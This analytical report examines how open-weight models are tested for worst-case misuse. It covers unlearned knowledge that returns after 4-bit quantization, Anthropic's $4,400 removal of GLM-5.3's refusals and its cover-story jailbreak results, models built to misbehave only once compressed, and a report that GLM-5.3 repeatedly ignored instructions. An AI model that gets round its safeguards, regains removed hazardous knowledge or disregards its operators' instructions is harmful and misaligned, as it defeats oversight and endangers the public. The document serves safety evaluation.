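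A screen should count answers such as "cannot be determined" separately, because *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found that models with fewer biased answers often abstained more. The screen should also cover several languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that compression reduced safety especially in languages other than English. Similarly, in Ferrara's July results, the rate of stereotypes rose under heavy compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed level in English and German. However, the questions differed between languages, which may explain Ferrara's results.

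## Removed knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. A compressed copy normally has at most about as much knowledge as its source, but a compressed copy of an unlearned model can have more. A developer could unlearn hazardous biology, test the 16-bit copy and accurately report that it fails a biology exam. If someone then rounds the weights to 4 bits, some of the removed knowledge may come back.

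Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tested it mainly on novels and news articles, not on biology. Later researchers have reproduced it only in part.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning needs two sets of text: a forget set with the material to remove, and a retain set with material the model should keep. Training then lowers

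total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still does well on the forget set. The retain loss, which is weighted by α, is high when the model does badly on the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues tested two forget losses. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers to avoid and makes smaller adjustments once the model has become less likely to produce them. The researchers tested each forget loss alone and with each of two retain losses, for six methods in total. One retain loss trains the model on the retain set, and the other penalises it for predicting that text differently from the original model.

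Gradient ascent alone ruins the model. The model scored zero on the forget set at every precision, but it also scored zero on the material it should have kept. Practical methods therefore change the weights as little as they can. Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.00001. Llama-3-8B's developer trained it at a peak rate 30 times as high.

### From 21 to 83 percent

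The experiments used models with 7 billion weights that had memorized either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels through extra training. After unlearning, the researchers gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, from 0 to 100. They also asked questions about the content. The table gives the results for the novels. "Kept knowledge" is the score on questions about related fan-written articles, which the model was supposed to remember.

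| Copy | Novel text, full precision | Novel text, 8 bits | Novel text, 4 bits | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matched to original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, trained on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
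| NPO, matched to original | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

The novels stayed forgotten at 8 bits, but at 4 bits three of the four unlearning methods lost most of their effect. Scores on the knowledge the models were meant to keep also moved to between 50 and 54 for all four methods, close to the compressed original model's 50.5. Compression raised these scores for three of the methods, which makes sense only if it undid much of the unlearning.

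Zhang and colleagues report that models retain 21 percent of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits, averaged over the methods with a retain loss. In their example, gradient ascent matched to the original retains 13.0 / 99.8 = 13 percent at full precision and 75.6 / 85.3 = 89 percent at 4 bits. The 85.3 is the score of the compressed original, which recites the novels less well than the uncompressed one.

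Applying the same arithmetic to both memorization scores, both datasets and all four methods gives averages of 23 and 86 percent, close to the published figures. Dividing instead by the scores of the uncompressed original model gives 62 percent at 4 bits. The published 83 percent therefore means that a 4-bit copy of the edited model scores almost as high on memorization as a 4-bit copy of the original.

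Forgetting should also be measured against a model that never trained on the removed material, rather than against zero. Such a model scored 33.1 on questions about the news articles, more than half the original model's 63.9, because some answers can be guessed and wrong answers can share words with the right one.

The choice of 4-bit method made little difference. On the news articles, the model trained with gradient ascent matched to the original scored 14.1 at full precision for reciting text, 33.8 after plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing facts about famous people by training a model to reply that it doesn't know the answer. The model's score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 at 4 bits.

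### Why a small edit disappears

Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the 4-bit copy has the same weight it would have had without the unlearning. If this happens to nearly every weight, rounding the edited model produces nearly the same file as rounding the original.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) give the exact condition in *Forgetting Only What Matters*. An edit from w to w′ vanishes when

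round(w′ / Δ) = round(w / Δ)

An edit of at least one full step always survives rounding. For example, moving a weight from 0.32 to 0.43 changes its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. A smaller edit survives if it crosses a rounding boundary. Moving a weight from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the boundary at 0.35 and causes the same change in the rounded value, which makes the edit five times as large.

Edits are also more likely to survive at 8 bits, where the step is a sixteenth as large. The weights 0.32 and 0.34 then round to 0.31875 and 0.3375, so most of the edit remains.

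*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much unlearning the news articles changed the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Unlearning left 83 percent of the weights unchanged, and the average change was about 0.00003. The step between 4-bit values was 0.268, and more than 99.9 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. That step is unrealistically large because the paper used one step size for the whole model. If the step were set separately for each block of weights, a block whose largest weight is 0.08 would have a step of 0.01, but a change of 0.00003 would still move a weight across a rounding boundary only about three times in a thousand.

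Unchanged weights cannot fully explain why the knowledge returns at 4 bits, because Mishra and Mehreen found that 99 percent of weights also rounded to the same value at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that the forgetting survived. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary may preserve the forgetting at 8 bits. If 100 weights are spread evenly between boundaries 0.1 apart and each moves up by 0.02, about 20 of them cross. Each of those 20 jumps by 0.1, so the total change is 2.0, the same as before rounding. A layer adds up thousands of weights, so some of the edit can survive in the sum. At 4 bits, the boundaries are farther apart, so fewer weights cross one and what remains of the edit depends more on chance.

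Each expert weight in gpt-oss, which was released at 4 bits, already sits exactly on an allowed value. If someone expanded the model to 16 bits, made small unlearning edits and rounded it back with the same scales, the rounding would erase every edit smaller than half the gap to the next allowed value. Applying the rounding during unlearning should avoid this, because the training would then measure forgetting in the 4-bit model itself. The unlearning experiments described here all used models first released at 16 bits or more.

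### Whether hazardous biology comes back

The most relevant test for dangerous capabilities gave a reassuring result. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, 1,273 of them on biology (*ICCU*, 2026). Besides NPO, they used RMU, which trains the model to produce a random pattern of internal activations when it reads hazardous text.

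| Method and test | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, hazardous biology (% correct) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| RMU, hazardous biology (% correct) | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| NPO, Harry Potter questions (score) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 |
| RMU, Harry Potter questions (score) | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |

Guessing gives 25 percent on the biology questions, so the knowledge that the two methods removed did not return. With 1,273 questions, the test would probably have detected a rise of five points. In the same experiments, however, the Harry Potter knowledge that NPO had removed did return. RMU's score on the novels fell at 4 bits, but its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the compressed model had become worse overall.

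Larger edits may be one reason for the difference, because Fan and colleagues tried learning rates up to five times the one Zhang and colleagues used. The knowledge also differs, since the models had memorized the novels in a short round of extra training, while Llama had learned its biology during its original training.

NPO's biology result is also less impressive than it looks. The NPO model repeated a meaningless string when asked one of the questions without answer options. When Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO copy solved none of the school mathematics problems it was given, while the RMU copy solved 90 percent. RMU is therefore better evidence that targeted removal can survive at 4 bits.

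Further training restored much more of the removed knowledge than compression did. After RMU, the larger model answered 32 percent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, and compression lowered that to 29 percent. A short round of training on the removed material raised it to 79 percent. After NPO, the model scored 36 percent both before and after compression, and 69 percent after training on the removed material. Training on unrelated tasks also raised the NPO model's score, to between 53 and 70 percent, so an ordinary user adapting the model could restore the knowledge by accident. The RMU model stayed between 32 and 36 percent under the same training.

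Results on the novels and news articles are also mixed. Mishra and Mehreen saw the recitation score for news articles rise from 0 to 24.4 at 4 bits, much as Zhang and colleagues had. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested the same six methods in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, and no recitation score rose by more than half a point. Unlearning had removed little from several of their models, so there was less to recover. But two models that had stopped reciting the novels while keeping most of the related knowledge still scored zero for recitation at 4 bits. Whether removed text returns seems to depend heavily on how the unlearning was tuned.

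### Unlearning methods built to survive compression

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge from returning by making larger edits, raising the learning rate tenfold. Because large edits throughout a model damage it, for the novels they changed only the 1 to 10 percent of the model's components that responded most strongly to the forget set. With NPO trained on the retain set, recitation at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0. With NPO matched to the original, it fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the 4-bit copy still answered questions about the novels as well as the compressed original did, scoring 36.9 against 36.8. One of the gradient-ascent copies dropped from 35.1 to 0.2 on a truthfulness test. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

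Abitante and colleagues concentrated the edits differently, by freezing the original weights, training a small set of additional ones at a high learning rate, and merging the two before compression. In the best case, the model scored zero before compression on both reciting the novels and answering questions about them. At 4 bits, it scored 0.14 on recitation and zero on the questions. The method barely worked on the news articles, where the recitation score before compression was 52.3, compared with 56.9 for the original model.

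Ranjan and colleagues edit only the layers that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. They report stronger forgetting than rival methods at 8 and 4 bits. At full precision, however, their gradient-ascent version left more memorized text than the method of Zhang and colleagues did, but it also kept more of the other knowledge.

Other researchers account for the rounding in the training goal. Mishra and Mehreen require the edited model's outputs on the forget set to differ from the original's by a minimum amount, and they conclude that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Their own results on the news articles contradict that conclusion, since in nine of the ten settings they tried, the 4-bit copy reproduced more of the articles than a copy made with the ordinary method. The requirement probably fails because many tiny edits can add up to a large change in the output,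 so it can be met without any single weight crossing a rounding boundary.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, simulate 4-bit rounding during unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set was 4.0 percent before rounding and 4.4 percent after, but accuracy on the material to keep was only 4.5 percent, compared with 52.1 percent with ordinary gradient ascent. They argue that no method they tested achieves strong forgetting, useful retained knowledge and resistance to rounding together. However, one run with another method, SalUn, met all three of their thresholds. Two repeats with different random seeds did not.

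Their evidence for the original problem is also limited. With ordinary gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8 to 26.2 percent under simulated rounding. But when they merged the trained weights into the model and converted it to a real 4-bit format, accuracy fell from 7.0 to 1.4 percent.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports the most encouraging figures. At 4 bits, a model treated with its method scored 5.8 for reciting the news articles and 28.8 on questions about them. These scores were 4.7 and 9.4 points higher than before rounding, but still lower than those of a 4-bit model that had never trained on the articles (20.1 and 35.4). On the novels, neither score rose. Some unlearning can therefore survive 4-bit rounding, but a developer cannot tell from a method's name whether it will.

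### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave the unwanted material out of the training data. Rounding then has no small edit to erase, because the model never learned the material. In the last row of the table on the novels, the model that never trained on them scored 14.3 for reciting their text at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. On questions about the news articles, the equivalent model rose only from 33.1 to 36.0.

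Those models were trained without a well-defined set of texts. They don't show how well filtering works for hazardous biology, because that knowledge overlaps with a great deal of ordinary training text, and a filter may miss some of it or remove useful science. Filtering also has to happen before the model learns the material. OpenAI filtered biology documents before training gpt-oss, whereas Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro after K3 had learned about security.

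### Testing a claim of removal

A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model should test compressed copies as well as the released one. For a model released at 16 bits, that means at least one 8-bit copy and the most popular 4-bit formats. For a model released at 4 bits, it means conversions to other 4-bit formats and to 2 bits.

As with refusal tests, each compressed copy needs a test of general ability to rule out a broken file. The developer should also compress the pre-unlearning model in the same way and test it, because its score shows what a complete return of the knowledge would look like. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison because the developer has no reason to publish the earlier version.

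Testing 4-bit copies matters for typical deployment as well as for misuse, because ordinary users who download one to save memory could recover removed knowledge without trying. An attacker can do the same with almost no effort or money, so even tests that assume an attacker with the fewest resources should include compressed copies. For attackers who can also retrain the model, a worst-case test has to include training on the removed material.

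Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap*.

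## GLM-5.3 and the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: testing for the worst case

A model that regains removed knowledge when quantized to 4 bits is one example of a copy more dangerous than the one its developer tested. A developer can guard against this by making the most dangerous copy it can before release and judging the release by that copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI announced on August 14, 2026, is a useful test of this approach. A competitor removed the model's refusals and published the cost, and Z.AI later helped write a framework that recommends worst-case testing.

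### A two-week delay before the weights

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At launch, Z.AI gave access only to selected security partners. It later opened the model more widely through an API and published the weights last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the delay lasted two weeks, which Z.AI spent on safety evaluation with its partners, and that the model has 320 billion weights.

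Z.AI delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons, to give defenders a short head start and itself time to change the model if the partners found something serious. Moonshot had also held back the weights of Kimi K3, for eleven days, but mainly so that others could get their software ready. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, anyone could download the same files the vetted partners had. The two most detailed outside assessments, from the US government's CAISI on September 17 and from Anthropic on September 29, came too late to affect the release decision.

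### Anthropic's tests of September 2026

Anthropic's assessment is Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier because of its skill at building exploits. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results:

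| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| 100 tasks on open-source programs: full control of what the program does next | 4% | 6% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 percent. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could be anything from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Mythos Preview. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

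On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. That test alone is weak support for the conclusion, because if each model tried each task once, a difference of four successes to none would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The researchers also used the model much as an attacker might. One of them had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. These are single cases and give no success rate, but they are more realistic than a benchmark.

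Anthropic ran everything in isolated environments and tested its own models without their safeguards. Vonk does not state the precision used for GLM-5.3 or whether the exploit tests used the original model or a copy without refusals. The weights would take up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits and 170 at 4.25 bits, so the hardware an attacker would need to repeat the results depends on the precision. Precision probably had less effect on the scores, since careful compression to 8 or 4 bits has only slightly reduced the capability of other large models.

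### The price of removing refusals

The released version of GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic removed most of those refusals by changing the weights, which took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The changed copy refused 2 to 12 percent of the same kind of request and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 processor-hours, or $1,200.

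Both sums are far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend. Many attackers could spend even less, because others posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

Anthropic also tried three ways of getting the model to take part in a simulated attack, with 50 trials of each. GLM-5.3 complied in 64 percent of trials when the prompt included a cover story, and in 92 percent with a method that relies on control over how the model runs. The copy with altered weights complied in every trial.

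Fasano and colleagues write that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Customers cannot attempt two of the three, because Anthropic's API gives no access to the weights or the necessary controls. Only the results for the cover story can be used to compare how well the two companies' models resist the same attack.

### A competitor's findings, checked against others

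Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. Vonk points out that Anthropic ended its analysis by urging governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Tests by other organisations are therefore a useful check.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to that time, about four months behind the best US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates a longer gap. Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's finding that the two were nearly level fits these estimates. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular,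 the best result the company had recorded for an open model.

The published ExploitBench scores seem inconsistent because they follow different scoring rules. Anthropic's figure of 12.2 percent is the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress. It reported 61.1 percent, compared with 100 percent for the best US model. Z.AI reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Comparing Anthropic's score for one model with CAISI's for another would be meaningless, even if both had tested identical weights.

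Anthropic's statement that Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute. GLM-5.3 refused most direct requests. Its refusals were easy to remove, but so were those of gpt-oss, whose refusal rate OpenAI cut almost to zero before release. If removable refusals do not count as meaningful, hardly any open-weight model has meaningful safeguards. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI similarly noted that people who host an open model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts. The cover story is better evidence of a weakness in GLM-5.3 itself, because it worked in most trials and required no access to the weights.

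### A framework based on many copies

In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In November, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework gives recommendations to developers of the most capable open models and cites GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice. Three of its eight contributors worked at Z.AI, so that example is no more independent than Anthropic's criticism.

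Tse and colleagues argue that because a developer cannot recall published weights or see what people do with them, it should consider a whole distribution of copies that others might make, rather than one deployed system. For dangerous capabilities, they recommend judging the model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through further training, which they call the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. This is the worst-case target, W(B) = max s(c) over C(B), but they give no figure for the budget B.

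They treat safeguards similarly. They say a developer should check whether a model's safeguards survive everything that someone with the weights might do to the model, including fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging with other models and inserting backdoors. They acknowledge that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these.

The framework then divides releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions of it, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend it. A staged release that ends with public weights has to meet the green-zone standard by the time the weights are published, because the yellow-zone restrictions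 stop working then.

Tse and colleagues do not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. Anthropic's results leave little doubt that people could obtain a capable copy that rarely refuses, so a green rating would depend on whether the added cyber risk was acceptable. The framework recommends judging this holistically, without a score, by considering the deployment environment, the likely attackers, the model's capability and society's ability to withstand harm. Outsiders cannot check where such a judgment sets the threshold, and the same is true of OpenAI's undisclosed process for deciding what counts as "High".

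Simulated tampering usually brings testers closer to a model's worst-case behaviour than ordinary testing does, but the worst behaviour they find is still only a lower bound on what the model could do. Tse and colleagues also claim too much in the framework when they write that tampering gives tighter upper bounds than ordinary testing.

### Four tiers of actor and the missing budget

The framework comes closest to stating a budget when it divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. The last column of the table shows Anthropic's results alongside the tiers.

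| Tier | Means | Evidence from GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, with no changes to the weights | Compliance in 64% of trials with a cover story; modified copies available for download |
| Skilled developers | One server and public tools for retraining or editing | Removing refusals takes about 11 days on eight processors, or three days with experience |
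| Professional teams | Capacity for full retraining and for building agents | Finding and combining unknown browser flaws in a day |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | No measurement |

The processor times are Anthropic's totals divided by eight, and they apply only if the model fits on the server. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, so the person would need newer hardware or a compressed copy.

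Tse and colleagues stress that the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. This is a good reason to count a stripped copy as available to anyone who can run the model. Few ordinary users could run GLM-5.3 at home, though, so most would have to rent a server or find a host willing to offer the stripped version.

The framework's top tier is too broad to define a useful worst case. For example, Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro in about three months. Before Moonshot filtered out the security data, the score on the company's own exploit test had risen from 33.3 percent to 90.5 percent. A rival with Moonshot's resources could in principle have done the same from K3's published weights. By the framework's standard, K3's upper envelope in July was therefore at least 90.5 percent, almost three times the released model's score.

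An actor with that much money, data and skill could also train a comparable model without K3. Testers would therefore have to measure marginal risk separately for each budget:

added capability at budget B = W(B, with the new weights) − W(B, without them)

With a budget of a few thousand dollars, an attacker can remove refusals and run the model but can't do much to improve it. The second term is then the score of the best open model already available, or of a closed one whose safeguards the attacker can get past. Both terms rise as the budget grows, and at a developer's budget the difference between them may almost disappear. The release probably adds most for attackers with mid-sized budgets, who can adapt a strong model but couldn't build one, and a single worst-case score for the richest attacker wouldn't show this.

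The budget should also include running time. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen describe, Z.AI counted the attack-development tasks that each model finished. GLM-5.3 finished 105 after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and then 247. Tripling the time raised GLM-5.3's total by 24 percent and Mythos 5's by 36 percent, so the gap between the two models also depends on how long the attacker can wait.

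A worst-case test can still be informative without a precise budget if the tester reports what was spent. "Removing the refusals cost us $4,400" is useful because anyone can compare that figure with what a student, a criminal group or a state could spend. The tester needs to state a budget limit only when claiming that nobody could do better.

### Would compression trigger another test?

Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, model architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or release mode, but they do not list compression.

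Whether quantization is one of the five changes that call for a new test depends on when the rounding happens. If Z.AI trained its next model with 4-bit rounding in place, as OpenAI and Moonshot did, that would be a change in post-training methods, and Z.AI should test again. If it rounded the finished GLM-5.3 to 4 bits and posted the file, the training data, training methods, architecture and tools would all stay the same. The new file would not be a change in release mode either, because the framework uses that term for the choice between an API, restricted access and open weights. On a plain reading, then, post-training quantization would not trigger a new test.

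The triggers also apply only to developers, but companies such as Unsloth and NVIDIA make many of the compressed copies that people use. Tse and colleagues say these companies need internal safety processes suited to their role, but don't name a test for them to run.

The framework already lists quantization among the changes that safeguards must survive, but a new test is still needed because quantization formats can affect safeguards very differently. In Kadadekar's experiments, one 4-bit format barely changed refusals, while two others removed most of them from the same small model. A developer could test only the first format before release, meet the requirement and miss the damage from the other two. Some formats may not exist until after the release.

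Compression also matters less to a determined attacker than its place on the list suggests, because someone who can remove almost all refusals for $1,200 does not need compression to weaken them. The main exception is a model from which the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge, since a 4-bit copy may restore some of it for free. People who compress a model to save memory are more exposed, because they may lose safeguards without knowing it. Adding "numerical precision or format" to the five triggers would cover both cases.

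### How the safety gap grows with model size

The framework recommends that developers estimate the "safety gap" before they begin training. The term comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published little or no evidence of testing their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published its paper on gpt-oss a month later.

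Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to measure how much accurate help a model gives with dangerous requests. No public test measures this directly, and publishing one with expert answers could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two separate results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous science × compliance with harmful requests

The accuracy comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that the unlearning researchers also used. To keep refusals from affecting it, the toolkit ignores what the model writes and takes whichever of A, B, C or D the model considers most likely. Compliance comes from a new set of open-ended requests, 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks, with an AI judge deciding whether the model helped. The safety gap is the difference between the two copies:

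safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability as released

They measured the gap for Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and it widened as the models got larger. A developer who tests only the released copies of a model family would therefore underestimate the danger most for the largest model.

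Part of this pattern follows from the formula. In a hypothetical example, suppose that removing safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent in both a small model and a large one, and that the small model answers 30 percent of the science questions correctly and the large one 70 percent. The gap is then 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 27 points for the small model and 0.70 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 63 points for the large one. Refusals were equally strong in both models, so the large model's wider gap comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

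The formula also counts correct guesses as capability. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25 percent right, and at 95 percent compliance its effective dangerous capability would be almost 24 points. Counting only accuracy above chance, as a share of the 75 points available, reduces the two gaps in the example to 6 and 54 points. The small model then looks close to harmless, which is more plausible, and the gap grows more steeply with model size.

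Another weakness is that the two factors come from different questions. A model might comply with every harmful request but answer the difficult ones incorrectly, and still do well on harmless multiple-choice questions. The product is a reasonable way to compare models of different sizes, but it can't show that a model gives working instructions.

Dombrowski and colleagues also provide training data for testing accidental loss of safeguards, which happens when fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals. But their software can't remove safeguards from quantized models, so a tester would have to expand gpt-oss to 16 bits first. On one server, the software can handle models with up to about 300 billion weights at 16 bits. GLM-5.3 is slightly over that limit, and Kimi K3 is about nine times the limit. The toolkit's results suggest that the largest models have the widest gaps,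 and these models are the hardest to test with it.

### What a refusal rate still measures

If anyone with $4,400 can remove a model's refusals, a refusal rate is almost useless for estimating what a determined attacker can get. It still matters for people who use the model as they find it. How much it matters overall depends on the share of harmful requests that go to stripped copies. If that share is f, the refusal rate of unmodified copies is r and that of stripped copies is r′, then

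harmful requests answered = (1 − f) × (1 − r) + f × (1 − r′)

Suppose that stripped copies refuse 5 percent of harmful requests. If only 1 percent of harmful requests go to stripped copies, raising r from 90 to 95 percent cuts the share of harmful requests answered from 10.9 to 5.9 percent. If 60 percent go to stripped copies, the same increase cuts the share only from 61 to 59 percent.

The right value of f depends on the harm. A teenager who asks an impulsive question about self-harm, or an employee who asks for something illegal without realising it, will probably use whatever copy is at hand. People planning a biological attack have a strong reason to look for a stripped copy. Refusal rates can therefore be good evidence about everyday harms but very poor evidence about catastrophic misuse, though a model card may list the rates for both in the same table.

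Refusals also make misuse somewhat harder. According to The Next Web, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, so a user did not need a cover story. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," because safeguards matter too. For an open model, the strength of this argument depends on how durable the safeguards are. A refusal stops someone who gives up after one attempt, but even the framework's lowest tier includes people who use published jailbreaks.

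For that tier, the usual refusal rate is too optimistic. GLM-5.3 refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, but it complied in 32 of 50 trials when given a cover story. The two tests used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that reported only the first would mislead readers about how the model responds to a slightly dishonest user. Reporting refusals with and without a few simple jailbreaks would take little extra work.

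Some accidents involve no harmful request. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in a separate set of Irregular's tests. A company that gives such a model access to its files needs to know how often this happens at the precision and with the software it plans to use. It can't learn this from the cost of removing refusals or from the most dangerous exploit a skilled attacker can build.

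A worst-case score also doesn't measure the model's benefits. Fasano and colleagues note that defenders can use GLM-5.3's skills to secure their own systems, and The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos thinks this argument is overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Deciding whether to release a model requires estimating both its harms and its benefits, and a higher worst-case score could mean more of either.

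### Testing the range of deployments

Gringras (2026) argues in *Safety Under Scaffolding* for testing every configuration separately instead of relying on a single overall score. The study, first published in March and revised in October, is about scaffolds, the software that breaks up a model's task, gives the model tools or combines several answers. A scaffold is part of the serving configuration, and it can change the model's behaviour even when the weights and precision stay the same.

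Gringras tested six leading models in four configurations. One sent each question directly to the model. ReAct had the model alternate between reasoning and actions, and the multi-agent scaffold used several instances of it. Map-reduce split each question into parts, gave them to separate workers and merged the results. The 60,112 graded answers covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

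Scores for some individual models changed much more than the average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points. A tester who found that map-reduce was the worst configuration for Opus, and then tested Llama 4 only with map-reduce, would have made Llama 4 look safer than it is in direct use. This is a serious problem for worst-case safety testing, because the tester has to search for the worst configuration again for each model and each kind of behaviour.

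Much of the 7.3-point drop may come from how map-reduce handled the questions. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered an open question and a final step turned their replies into a choice. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the two versions also used different graders. Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. The 7.3-point drop is therefore better evidence that safety scores depend on the configuration than that map-reduce makes models dangerous.

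It also doesn't show how much precision matters, because Gringras used the models through their APIs and varied only the scaffolds and question formats. Scaffolds explained 0.5 percent of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent. If precision behaves similarly, a developer with a limited budget may learn more from adding a different kind of safety test than from running the same one on another compressed copy. But precision may matter more than scaffolds do, since some small AWQ and GPTQ models showed large drops in refusals.

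For ordinary use, the study supports testing the range of configurations that a developer expects people to run. But an attacker can choose a configuration that the developer didn't plan for. Evaluators could find GLM-5.3 acceptable in every intended customer-service system and coding tool without testing a copy that has had its refusals removed.

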